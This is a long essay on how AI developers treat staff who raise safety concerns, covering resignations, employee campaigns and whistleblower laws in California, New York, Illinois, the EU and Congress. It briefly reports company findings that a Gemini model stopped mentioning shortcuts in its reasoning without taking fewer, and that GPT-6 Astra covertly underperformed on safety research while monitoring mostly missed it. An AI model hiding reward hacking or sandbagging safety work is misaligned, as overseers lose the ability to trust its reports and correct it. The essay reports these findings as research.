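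The choice depends partly on the job. If a safety tester leaves, managers may hardly mind, because they lose a source of delay, much as the Nigerian railway hardly minded losing its angriest customers. If a pretraining researcher such as Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who helps it build the next model, which puts more pressure on management. Bengio's argument is therefore strongest for staff who care about safety but work on making models more capable, and fairly weak for a tester whose managers have recently delayed a release because of a bad result.

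Staff who resign can also take their expertise somewhere useful. Benton joined METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, because he thought the public could not demand restraint from companies whose work it cannot see. But METR depends on the companies for access, so it too needs people inside them who are willing to cooperate.

### When the threat to leave serves management

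The threat of exit, which Hirschman expected to strengthen critics, strengthened the chief executive at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

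The OpenAI employees' threat to resign was believable because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. An employee who resigns alone has to find a new job and leave friends behind, but these employees could have moved together and kept the same boss and much of the same work. The board would have been left running a company with almost no staff. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

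OpenAI's Superalignment team made up less than 3% of the staff. The company could have kept operating even if the whole team had threatened to resign over a safety concern. When staff can easily leave, the most power therefore goes to whichever group can leave in the largest numbers, and at an AI developer that group will usually side with a popular chief executive.

A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a podcast that year that staff had been led to believe OpenAI would collapse if Altman did not return, and that some feared retaliation. If she was right, some of the staff who signed the letter may have privately supported the board.

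### Staff who cannot leave easily

Some people at AI developers would find it much harder to change jobs than Coxon or Benton. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or leave the country. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier cost calculation needed three months to find work, which would have been too long. Someone whose employer has applied for their permanent residence, which can take many years for people from countries with long queues, such as India, may also have to restart part of the process at a new company.

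Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson found evidence from other industries that immigration worries can suppress complaints. When American police began sharing fingerprints with immigration authorities, the safety regulator received fewer complaints from workplaces with many Hispanic workers, while injuries there rose. An AI researcher with a valid visa is far safer than a worker who fears deportation, but a manager who knows when the visa expires still has some power over the researcher.

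In Britain, a non-compete clause may make it harder to leave by barring staff from working for a competitor for a set period afterwards. California doesn't enforce such clauses, but British courts do if they consider them reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to stop some London staff from joining competitors for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, while continuing to pay them. These researchers lose little income, but a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes so quickly. A non-compete clause may still allow them to join a university or a safety charity, so it restricts people who want to join a competitor more than people who want to leave in protest.

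Contractors are in the weakest position. Many rate a model's answers or try to provoke harmful ones, so they may see a problem before safety researchers do. They usually have no shares in the AI developer and work for another firm, which can end their work at short notice. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some alleged retaliation. Google replied that the contractors were employees of the contracting firm GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Google's parent company.

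Staff who can easily leave could speak up for those who can't, as Bray did for Amazon's warehouse workers. But the warehouse workers had themselves asked office staff for support. A contractor who rates a model's answers through an outside firm may not know any of the researchers who use the ratings.

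## Where disagreement is tolerated or changes a decision

Journalists write about people who resign or lose their jobs, but seldom about an engineer who reports a flaw that colleagues quickly fix. Anyone who relies on the press will therefore see more conflict at AI developers than a typical employee does.

### The selection problem

In an invented example, the staff of one company raise 1,000 safety concerns in a year. Managers act on 600 of them, reject 300 with reasons and ignore 90. The other ten end with the employee leaving. Suppose reporters hear of half the departures but only one in 200 of the other cases. The public then reads about five departures and about five other cases, so departures make up half the coverage even though they followed only 1% of the concerns.

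Unreported cases include bad outcomes as well as good ones. A tester who stays after managers ignore their advice is no more newsworthy than one whose advice managers took, and newspapers won't report on someone who accepts money for silence. Companies also have press offices to publicise the concerns they acted on. Outsiders therefore can't work out from the published cases how common each outcome is.

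A single employee who openly called an AI developer's work dangerous and kept their job is enough to disprove the claim that AI developers force out everyone who says so.

### Open dissent without known punishment

The best-known example is a post in which Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the rest of the post. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He considered the risk from existing models low.

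Nobody has reported that Anthropic punished him. A spokesperson told CNN, whose report KSL carried, that the company had "always been transparent" about the risks. Hubinger pointed readers to Anthropic's August risk report. In it, according to Maxwell, the company rated the risk of AI causing a catastrophe by doing research by itself as low, but admitted it was less confident of this than before.

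The case is weaker evidence against abjection than it looks, because Anthropic's staff already see themselves as people who worry about what they build. Amodei had told the *New York Times* in February that something would go wrong with somebody's AI system, "hopefully not ours". A high estimate of the danger fits that self-image. Admitting that Anthropic has no plan fits it less well, and Hubinger softened that admission by praising the company's efforts. A harder test would be how Anthropic treated a current employee who argued that the company makes the danger worse, as Zarkesh did after leaving.

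The open letter of July 2026 has a similar limitation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories from AI companies, and later press reports put the number at nearly 1,400. Korbak and colleagues count 394 from OpenAI, roughly a tenth of its staff. Leo Gao, who works there, added a comment under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down alone, and employees who signed were hardly dissenting from company leaders when Amodei, Pachocki and Chen signed too.

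### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 and 2026

Google's managers wanted to continue working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, but staff changed that decision. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the programme, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

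Google removed that promise in February 2025, and in 2026 it signed a new AI deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he had lunch with Jeff Dean, tried to mobilise well-known researchers at a conference, and messaged the chief executive when nobody else responded. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, so Turner had reason to expect some sympathy from senior leadership. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. By Turner's account, nobody evaluated the framework he had proposed, and Google quietly signed the deal.

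*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October, objecting to present military work rather than to a future catastrophe. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or objected, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

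None of these people is known to have lost a job for objecting. They could speak at length to senior managers, but it made no visible difference. Google's leaders may simply have disagreed with them. Turner addresses the argument that the company should work with Western democracies to stay ahead of China, and replies that it could do so without accepting every demand.

### Two reversals at OpenAI in 2026

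OpenAI's managers gave way on a similar contract. Early in 2026 Anthropic abandoned a Pentagon deal rather than relax its ban on mass surveillance, and OpenAI made its own deal instead. According to Townhall, almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's decision. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that by 3 March OpenAI was calling its agreement "rushed" and adding explicit limits. Under the new terms, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system to spy on US citizens, including by analysing personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA could use the system only after a further change to the contract.

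Staff were not the only source of pressure on OpenAI to change its Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes customers cancelling ChatGPT and moving to Anthropic's Claude, which reached first place in Apple's app store. Employees of both OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, but only OpenAI is known to have lost customers over the issue and then changed its terms. This suggests that customers mattered, though the companies differ in many other ways. OpenAI kept the contract, and critics worried that allowing "all lawful purposes" left the military a lot of discretion.

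The second reversal concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's connection with the fund. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that Kwon had given staff a preview of the post.

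Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. They gave an average of about $31,000 each, and their combined donations were less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given. All seven still worked at OpenAI when the story appeared in July.

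By 1 October Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the matter had become "so much of a distraction". Lovely credits the employees with the decision. Both explanations could be true, since angry staff are a distraction, but bad publicity before an election would also be one. Leading the Future had already received the first $25 million.

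A third reversal, OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements in 2024, followed press reports more than a staff campaign. Employees did not get a company to cancel or delay a model in any of these cases.

### Bad news that companies publish about their own models

Developers also report results that make their products look bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training mistake in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often but did not necessarily take fewer, so someone reading its reasoning could have wrongly thought it was improving.

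In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed less of the work when it was framed as safety research than when it was framed as making models more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this, and its researchers had not found the exact cause.

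Somebody had to notice each of these problems, write it up and get it through the company's review, so at least on these subjects, researchers could publish unwelcome findings. But both companies also had something to gain from publishing. Google used its mistake to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, and a laboratory that reports its own faults looks competent. Outsiders also can't count the findings that reviewers held back. The evidence would be more persuasive if a company published a bad result just before a launch and then postponed the launch because of it.

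### Is it safer to criticise a model than a strategy?

These publications suggest that the record could be mixed if staff are allowed to report bad news about models, because finding it is their job, but risk their position when they criticise strategy or leaders. Morrison and Milliken's model of silence led to a similar expectation about safety testers.

| Case | Subject of the criticism | What followed | Does it fit? |
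|---|---|---|---|
| Findings by Google and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Models | The companies published them | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo to OpenAI's board | Management | A warning, then dismissal; OpenAI denies the connection | Yes, if his account is right |
| Sit-ins at Google over a contract with Israel, 2024 | Strategy | Google fired dozens of staff, citing disruption | Yes, unless the disruption was the real reason |
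| Turner's campaign at Google | Strategy | No known punishment; Google signed anyway | Only partly |
| Hubinger's post | Anthropic's lack of a plan | No known punishment | No |
| Brundage's view that OpenAI was unready | Strategy | He expected leaders to find it uncontroversial | No |
| Seven donors at OpenAI | The president's politics | No known punishment | No |
| OpenAI staff on the Pentagon contract | Strategy | New limits in the contract | No |
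| Balesni's and Korbak's work on monitoring | Models | Dismissal; OpenAI gives other reasons | No, if their account is right |
| Gebru's paper at Google | Models | Google ended her employment, citing an email | No, if the paper was the real reason |

These cases happened to become public, so counting them would prove little. But the exceptions are clear enough that the distinction does not work as a rule. People at OpenAI spent their own money to oppose its president and stayed at the company, and two people whose subject was model monitoring lost their jobs.

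Technical and strategic disagreements overlap. A finding that a model can break into computer networks is technical, but it becomes a matter of strategy once someone proposes delaying the launch. Two OpenAI employees were reportedly able to warn executives about poor monitoring during tests, but what they wanted would have taken time.

The cost of the remedy may therefore predict a manager's response better than the subject of the disagreement does. Adding clauses to a contract costs little, and so does a research paper about a mistake that engineers have already corrected. Cost would also explain why Google responded differently in 2018 and 2026, if military AI had become more valuable to the company in the meantime. This commercial explanation doesn't depend on disgust or threatened identity. It doesn't explain why OpenAI slowed down its next model in August 2026, which was presumably expensive,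 but the company had named a threshold in advance, so nobody had to win an argument about strategy first.

### When inviting criticism disarms it

A company can let its staff criticise almost anything and still change very little. In *Elusive domination and the fate of critique in neo-participative management*, Daudigeos, Edwards and colleagues (2021) argue that this can be a form of control. Older theories hold that people obey because they consent or because they don't notice who has power over them. Under what they call elusive domination, workers notice, complain openly and carry on working. If they are right, Hubinger's post and the July letter do not show that AI developers are open to challenge.

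Their example is a French pastry manufacturer they call COOKIZ. In 2006 its managers began a programme of "liberating management". They removed clocks and formal appraisals and let production teams take part in decisions such as recruitment. They once stopped the lines at the main plant for a day so that all 450 employees could discuss the company's future, and one worker recalled writing wishes on a tablecloth.

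Daudigeos and colleagues think such a company leaves its critics little to argue against by adopting their arguments. The managers at COOKIZ talked about autonomy and rebellion themselves, and presented both as good for profits. Something similar could happen when the head of an AI developer signs a letter about slowing AI development, or when an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agrees with the recommendations of three people the company has just fired.

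Criticism also depends on stable rules and roles. COOKIZ replaced supervisors with loosely defined "technical experts" and kept changing people's tasks, so workers had few rules they could cite to show that a decision was unfair. Nobody could question the constant change itself or the drive for profit. Korbak and colleagues made a related complaint about OpenAI, writing that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

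The third mechanism works on emotions. Anger often starts protests, but COOKIZ welcomed only cheerful suggestions. Line workers asked for a new pump to keep the chocolate and vanilla fillings from mixing. Managers said it was too expensive, though one worker pointed out that they were willing to pay for people to leave the line and attend meetings. Those who skipped the meetings felt like "the bad guys". Kwon's memo about building solutions could similarly discourage OpenAI's economists.

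The evidence is thin. Daudigeos and colleagues call their article theoretical, and the case is a short illustration from one researcher's fieldwork. Their most striking figure is that 18 of 27 supervisors resigned between 2006 and 2013, but that is about 15% of the remaining supervisors each year, which wouldn't be remarkable in many workplaces. The company was also abolishing supervisors' jobs, so they had a good reason to leave regardless of what happened to their criticism. One former supervisor, who had done the job for 20 years, cried while describing how useless she felt, but her distress could have come from losing a role she knew.

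### What could count against elusive domination?

A determined defender of the theory could make it fit any response from managers. Ignoring a complaint would count as domination, agreeing with it as absorbing it, and acting on it as a small concession made to protect something bigger. Used this way, the theory can't be proved wrong, so managers' responses give no reason to believe it.

The researchers expect that criticism could become effective again if workers questioned the conventions that managers treat as sacred, or expressed anger in meetings where only cheerfulness was welcome. Some production teams at COOKIZ had already begun to accept conflict as healthy. This implies that effective criticism is possible and that an observer could recognise it.

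Before looking at the evidence from an AI developer, researchers could agree on three conditions for judging a change that follows pressure from staff. The change should require the company to give up something its managers wanted, concern a question they had treated as closed, and last at least two years. A change that met all three conditions would be evidence against elusive domination at that company.

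Maven comes closest to meeting the conditions. Google gave up a contract it had wanted, and its promise about weapons stood for more than six years, although critics disputed how strictly the company kept it. Google owned the principles it wrote in response to the protest and could rewrite them, as it did in 2025. That doesn't make the promise meaningless for the years it stood, particularly for anyone whose work would otherwise have gone into a weapon. OpenAI's changes in 2026 are too recent to meet the third condition, and the company gave up less to make them.

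### A study of concerns from start to finish

To measure how an AI developer treats disagreement, researchers need to follow concerns from the moment employees have them, rather than wait for some to reach the press. An outside team with two years' access to a company could do it in five steps:

1. Every three months, ask a random sample of staff in confidence whether they had a safety concern, what it was about and whether they raised it.
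2. Trace each raised concern through messages, minutes and documents, with the employee's permission.
3. Record whether a manager answered with reasons, whether anything changed, and whether the change was still in place a year later.
4. Have independent experts judge how serious and well founded each concern was, without knowing what the managers did.
5. Compare the later pay, ratings and projects of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who had concerns and kept quiet.

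Invented results show why the team would have to measure each stage separately:

| | Concerns about models | Concerns about strategy or leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had a concern | 400 | 200 |
| They raised it | 300 (75%) | 60 (30%) |
| Managers answered it, as a share of those raised | 270 (90%) | 50 (83%) |
| Something changed, as a share of those raised | 150 (50%) | 3 (5%) |
| Something changed, as a share of all concerns | 37.5% | 1.5% |

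Most people with a strategic concern never mentioned it, and those who did almost never changed anything. With only sixty cases, the true rate of change is uncertain, but it would probably lie between 1% and 14%, far below the 50% for models. A company that published only its response rates, 90% and 83%, would look about equally open on both subjects.

The experts' judgements in the fourth step matter because managers should not act on every concern. If the strategic concerns were mostly vague or mistaken, 5% might be the right figure. The team should therefore compare concerns that the experts rated equally serious and that would have cost about the same to fix. If the gap between the two subjects disappears, cost or quality explains it, but if it remains, managers are treating strategy itself as off limits.

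Each theory would then predict a different pattern. Organisational silence predicts that many staff who have concerns never raise them. Exclusion predicts that people who raise concerns do worse afterwards than those who kept quiet, even when the experts thought they were right. Elusive domination predicts that staff speak freely, get friendly answers and suffer no harm, but that their serious concerns change nothing when acting on them would be expensive.

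The survey would miss criticisms that nobody at the company has thought of, and these are the ones du Plessis expects implicit censorship to affect. Visiting specialists could review some of the same projects and write down their own concerns. If several visitors noticed a serious problem that no employee had mentioned, even in confidence, it would be worth investigating.

The team could also run an experiment in which managers of half the teams, chosen at random, had to answer every concern in writing within two weeks and name anything they would change. Managers of the other half would start six months later. If staff in the first half raised more concerns and managers acted on more of the well-founded ones, answering would be helping. If satisfaction rose but decisions stayed the same, Daudigeos and colleagues would have better evidence than they got from the pastry factory.

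## Whether reporting channels and legal protection reach these mechanisms

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers argued in the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that these laws did not cover much of what worried them, because many of the risks were "not yet regulated". For example, a researcher who believes a model could help somebody make a biological weapon may be unable to name a law that the company would break by releasing it.

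Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. They asked developers for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishing critics through their vested equity
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body
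- a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

Developers and lawmakers have since made progress on exit agreements and anonymous channels. No American AI law yet protects someone who goes public.

### The developers' own channels

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. That same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI mentioned protection for employees who alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct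 with hotlines and promises not to retaliate, but these cover misconduct of every kind, including bribery and harassment, and may offer little guidance to an engineer who doubts a safety test.

Outsiders cannot check how well the companies keep these promises, because none is known to publish how many safety reports it receives or what came of them. A low number would also be hard to interpret. In a 2020 study of internal reporting systems at more than 900 American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff used the systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, but the finding does suggest that a company with few reports is not necessarily safe.

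### Who may report what

Legal protection depends heavily on where an employee works.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
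| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency | No right to sue under the act itself |
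| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Set by each country |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

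### California's threshold

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

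LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes what this excludes. An expected 49 deaths would apparently be too few to qualify, and a cyberattack that a person ordered a model to carry out would not count, however large the damage. Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for the risk of incidents. A broad reading would include anyone in information security, while a narrow one would include only part of the safety team. LawAI expects most people whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the journalist Jason Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still thought the law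 a step forward because it recognised that staff need a secure channel.

Employees outside the safety team have another route, because Californian law already protects anyone who reports a violation of law. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published safety framework or to mislead people about it. Staff can therefore report more when a company has described its safeguards precisely, and a company can limit this by promising little.

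SB 53 would clearly cover few of the public disputes at AI developers. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring would have one of the better cases, because they went to managers and the danger involved models acting without oversight. Turner's objections to Google's Pentagon contract would not qualify to the extent that they concerned lawful government activity, which the act excludes. Korbak spoke to METR, an outside evaluator, and Robinson wrote for a magazine. The act's list of recipients includes neither outside evaluators nor the public.

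The law's burden of proof is fairly favourable to the employees it covers. An employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief early in the case, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so.

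According to LawAI, California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of revenue. Damages in a lawsuit could be much larger, so any real deterrent depends on employees being willing to sue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act contains no protection for staff. The original bill included such protection, but lawmakers removed it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the sponsor, Alex Bores, said his office believed the state's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

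Bores had a good argument. New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public without requiring 50 casualties, even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so a company can't argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing what it paid them to do. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* also counts independent contractors as employees. In these respects, a contractor who tests models in New York has better protection than one in California, where most of the big developers are.

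Illinois copied California's rules on who may report what. Both the Illinois act and California's SB 53 require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as making the Illinois act stronger. The Illinois act is weaker in court because the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* creates no private right to sue, and its whistleblower section lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders. According to a summary by BillTrack50, the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, so an employee would probably have to sue under that law.

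### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the person who made it what they have done and why. Staff may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The directive also protects a whistleblower's relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. SB 53 has no such protection for relatives, which LawAI considers a serious omission in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

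The directive bans reprisals including ostracism and psychiatric referrals, which closely resemble what Kenny and colleagues' interviewees described. But it protects only people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law or an attempt to defeat its purpose. An employee in San Francisco can write to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, but would have trouble enforcing European protection against a Californian employer.

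British law protects Google DeepMind's London staff if they report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It has done so for more than 25 years. For such reports, they had much of the protection sought in the "Right to Warn" letter long before two people from their company signed it.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027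 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). By early December, no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers was known to be in force.

The bill would lower California's threshold to any "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase that federal courts have interpreted for decades. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to an added condition that the company must have failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. An employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a new committee or a memo. Gitau and colleagues support the bill and helped to organise the campaign for better protection, but readers can check this criticism against the bill's wording.

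The bill's remedies would compensate an ordinary employee more fully than one who loses valuable shares. If double back pay covered only salary, the hypothetical AI researcher from the earlier cost calculation, who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for three months, would receive $200,000. That is 3% of the researcher's $6.7 million loss, most of which was unvested shares. The bank employee, who earned $120,000 a year and was out of work for three years, would receive $720,000, or 73% of a $980,000 loss. Both could claim further damages, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might dismiss the value of private shares as speculative. They recommend adding a sentence to the bill that explicitly defines taking away equity as retaliation.

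They also want Congress to punish companies for imposing silencing agreements, even if nobody enforces them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that March that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage whistleblowing even when the agreements have no legal force, because employees don't know that. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, already has such a rule and used it to win an $18 million penalty in one case. Whistleblowers wrote to the SEC in 2024 alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

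Federal financial law may already protect some staff. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic and SpaceX, can report securities violations. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that these could include violations in how a company markets its technology or attracts investors. A researcher who knows that a prospectus misdescribes a safety test might therefore have a stronger claim than one who thinks the test was too easy.

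Congress could also weaken the protections staff already have. A bipartisan House draft would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition had already opposed any federal override of state AI laws as a threat to whistleblowers. If California could no longer require developers to follow their safety frameworks, employees could no longer report a breach of a framework as a breach of the law.

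### The lawsuit against xAI

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs an AI safety think tank. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that he warned about discrimination as well as safety in xAI's chatbot, Grok. Bias in a chatbot is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so that part of his claim would probably have to rely on an older law.

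A complaint presents only one side, and no ruling in the case was publicly known by December. No court is known to have decided a retaliation claim under SB 53 either. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employee reports, which SB 53 requires from January 2027, may show whether anyone is using the law. It will give only anonymous totals, and a low total would be as hard to interpret as a low number of calls to a hotline.

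### Trade secrets and real leaks

Employers have good reasons to limit what staff may disclose, just as they do to review papers before publication. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues for stronger protection but acknowledges that lawmakers must weigh it against legitimate trade secrets. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

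SB 53 addresses some of these concerns by limiting who may receive a report. The Attorney General must consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. A developer may also discipline an employee for unrelated misconduct, even while a court order protects that employee from retaliation. A company therefore remains free to investigate real leaks, which it must do to protect its models from thieves and foreign spies.

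Investigators can use the same email logs and access records to identify an anonymous whistleblower as they use to find a leaker. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who made an internal report. A company could reduce this risk by having an outside firm run the reporting channel and keeping the channel's records away from the security team, though staff would still have to trust a firm that their employer pays.

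### What experience with other laws suggests

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Gitau and colleagues report that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress closed this gap in 2010. California's law could cause similar problems because it protects employees with responsibility for the risk of incidents but does not define who they are.

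Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied decisions from the act's first three years and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. Some of the losing claims were surely weak, and win rates don't count settlements or employers who behaved better because of the law. Still, someone deciding whether to speak up has little reason to rely on winning.

In *Regulators of Last Resort* (2024), Kenny argues that the law often fails whistleblowers, and that those who succeed depend on partners such as journalists, lawyers and campaign groups. Amazon's dismissal of Smalls fits this argument, since he gained attention through politicians and unions rather than a court. But researchers hear more often about whistleblowers who found allies, so successful cases alone cannot show how much difference the allies made. A fair comparison would include people with equally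 good claims who had legal protection but no allies.

A lawsuit can also worsen an exclusion that has already begun. It makes the employee the company's opponent and former colleagues possible witnesses. It can last for years, and the employer may use the employee's distress as evidence. Even an employee who wins reinstatement returns to a team that has heard the employer's version throughout the case.

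### What the law can and cannot change

| Mechanism | What existing law offers | What it misses | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from fear | Bans on retaliation; anonymous channels | Fear of disappointing colleagues | An outside firm that receives reports |
| Silence from futility | Updates on what the company has done | Updates can arrive while nothing changes | A reasoned answer from whoever makes the decision |
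| Criticism that nobody forms | Almost nothing | Staff have nothing to report | Visiting specialists |
| Collective instruction | Bans on false statements about catastrophic risk | True but selective descriptions | A dated record of dissenting views |
| The making of a deject | Compensation for dismissal or demotion | Colleagues who avoid the critic | Separate inquiries into the concern and the person |
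| The uninhabitable post | A claim if losses followed a protected report | Reorganisations that affect a whole team | A protected budget and guaranteed access to results |

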